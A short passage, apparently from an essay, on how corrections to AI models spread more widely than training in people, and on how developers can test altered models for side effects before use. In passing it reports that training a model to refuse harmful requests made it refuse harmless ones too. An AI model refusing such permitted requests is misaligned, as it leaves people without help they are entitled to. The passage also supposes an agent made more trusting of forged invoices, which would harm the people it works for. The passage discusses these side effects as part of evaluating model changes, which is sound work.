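The effects of training seem to spread too little in people, while a change to a model can affect more than intended. Training a model to refuse harmful requests made it refuse harmless ones too, and when Wu and Shi steered Gemma towards seeing more malice, its ratings of other motives also changed. A change meant to make an agent more charitable towards colleagues could also make it more trusting of forged invoices.

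Developers can look for such side effects before anyone relies on the altered model. They can test the old and new versions on the same accidents, attacks and ambiguous acts, compare their estimates, and discard the new version if it misses too many attacks. A therapist, by contrast, cannot test a treatment on a copy of the patient. Once a correction works, developers can apply it to every copy, though any flaw in it will reach every copy too.

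People can alter an AI agent directly, so its harmful misreadings of others are less likely to last than a human's, provided that someone notices them. Someone could notice, for instance, by dealing with a few of the people the agent distrusts.
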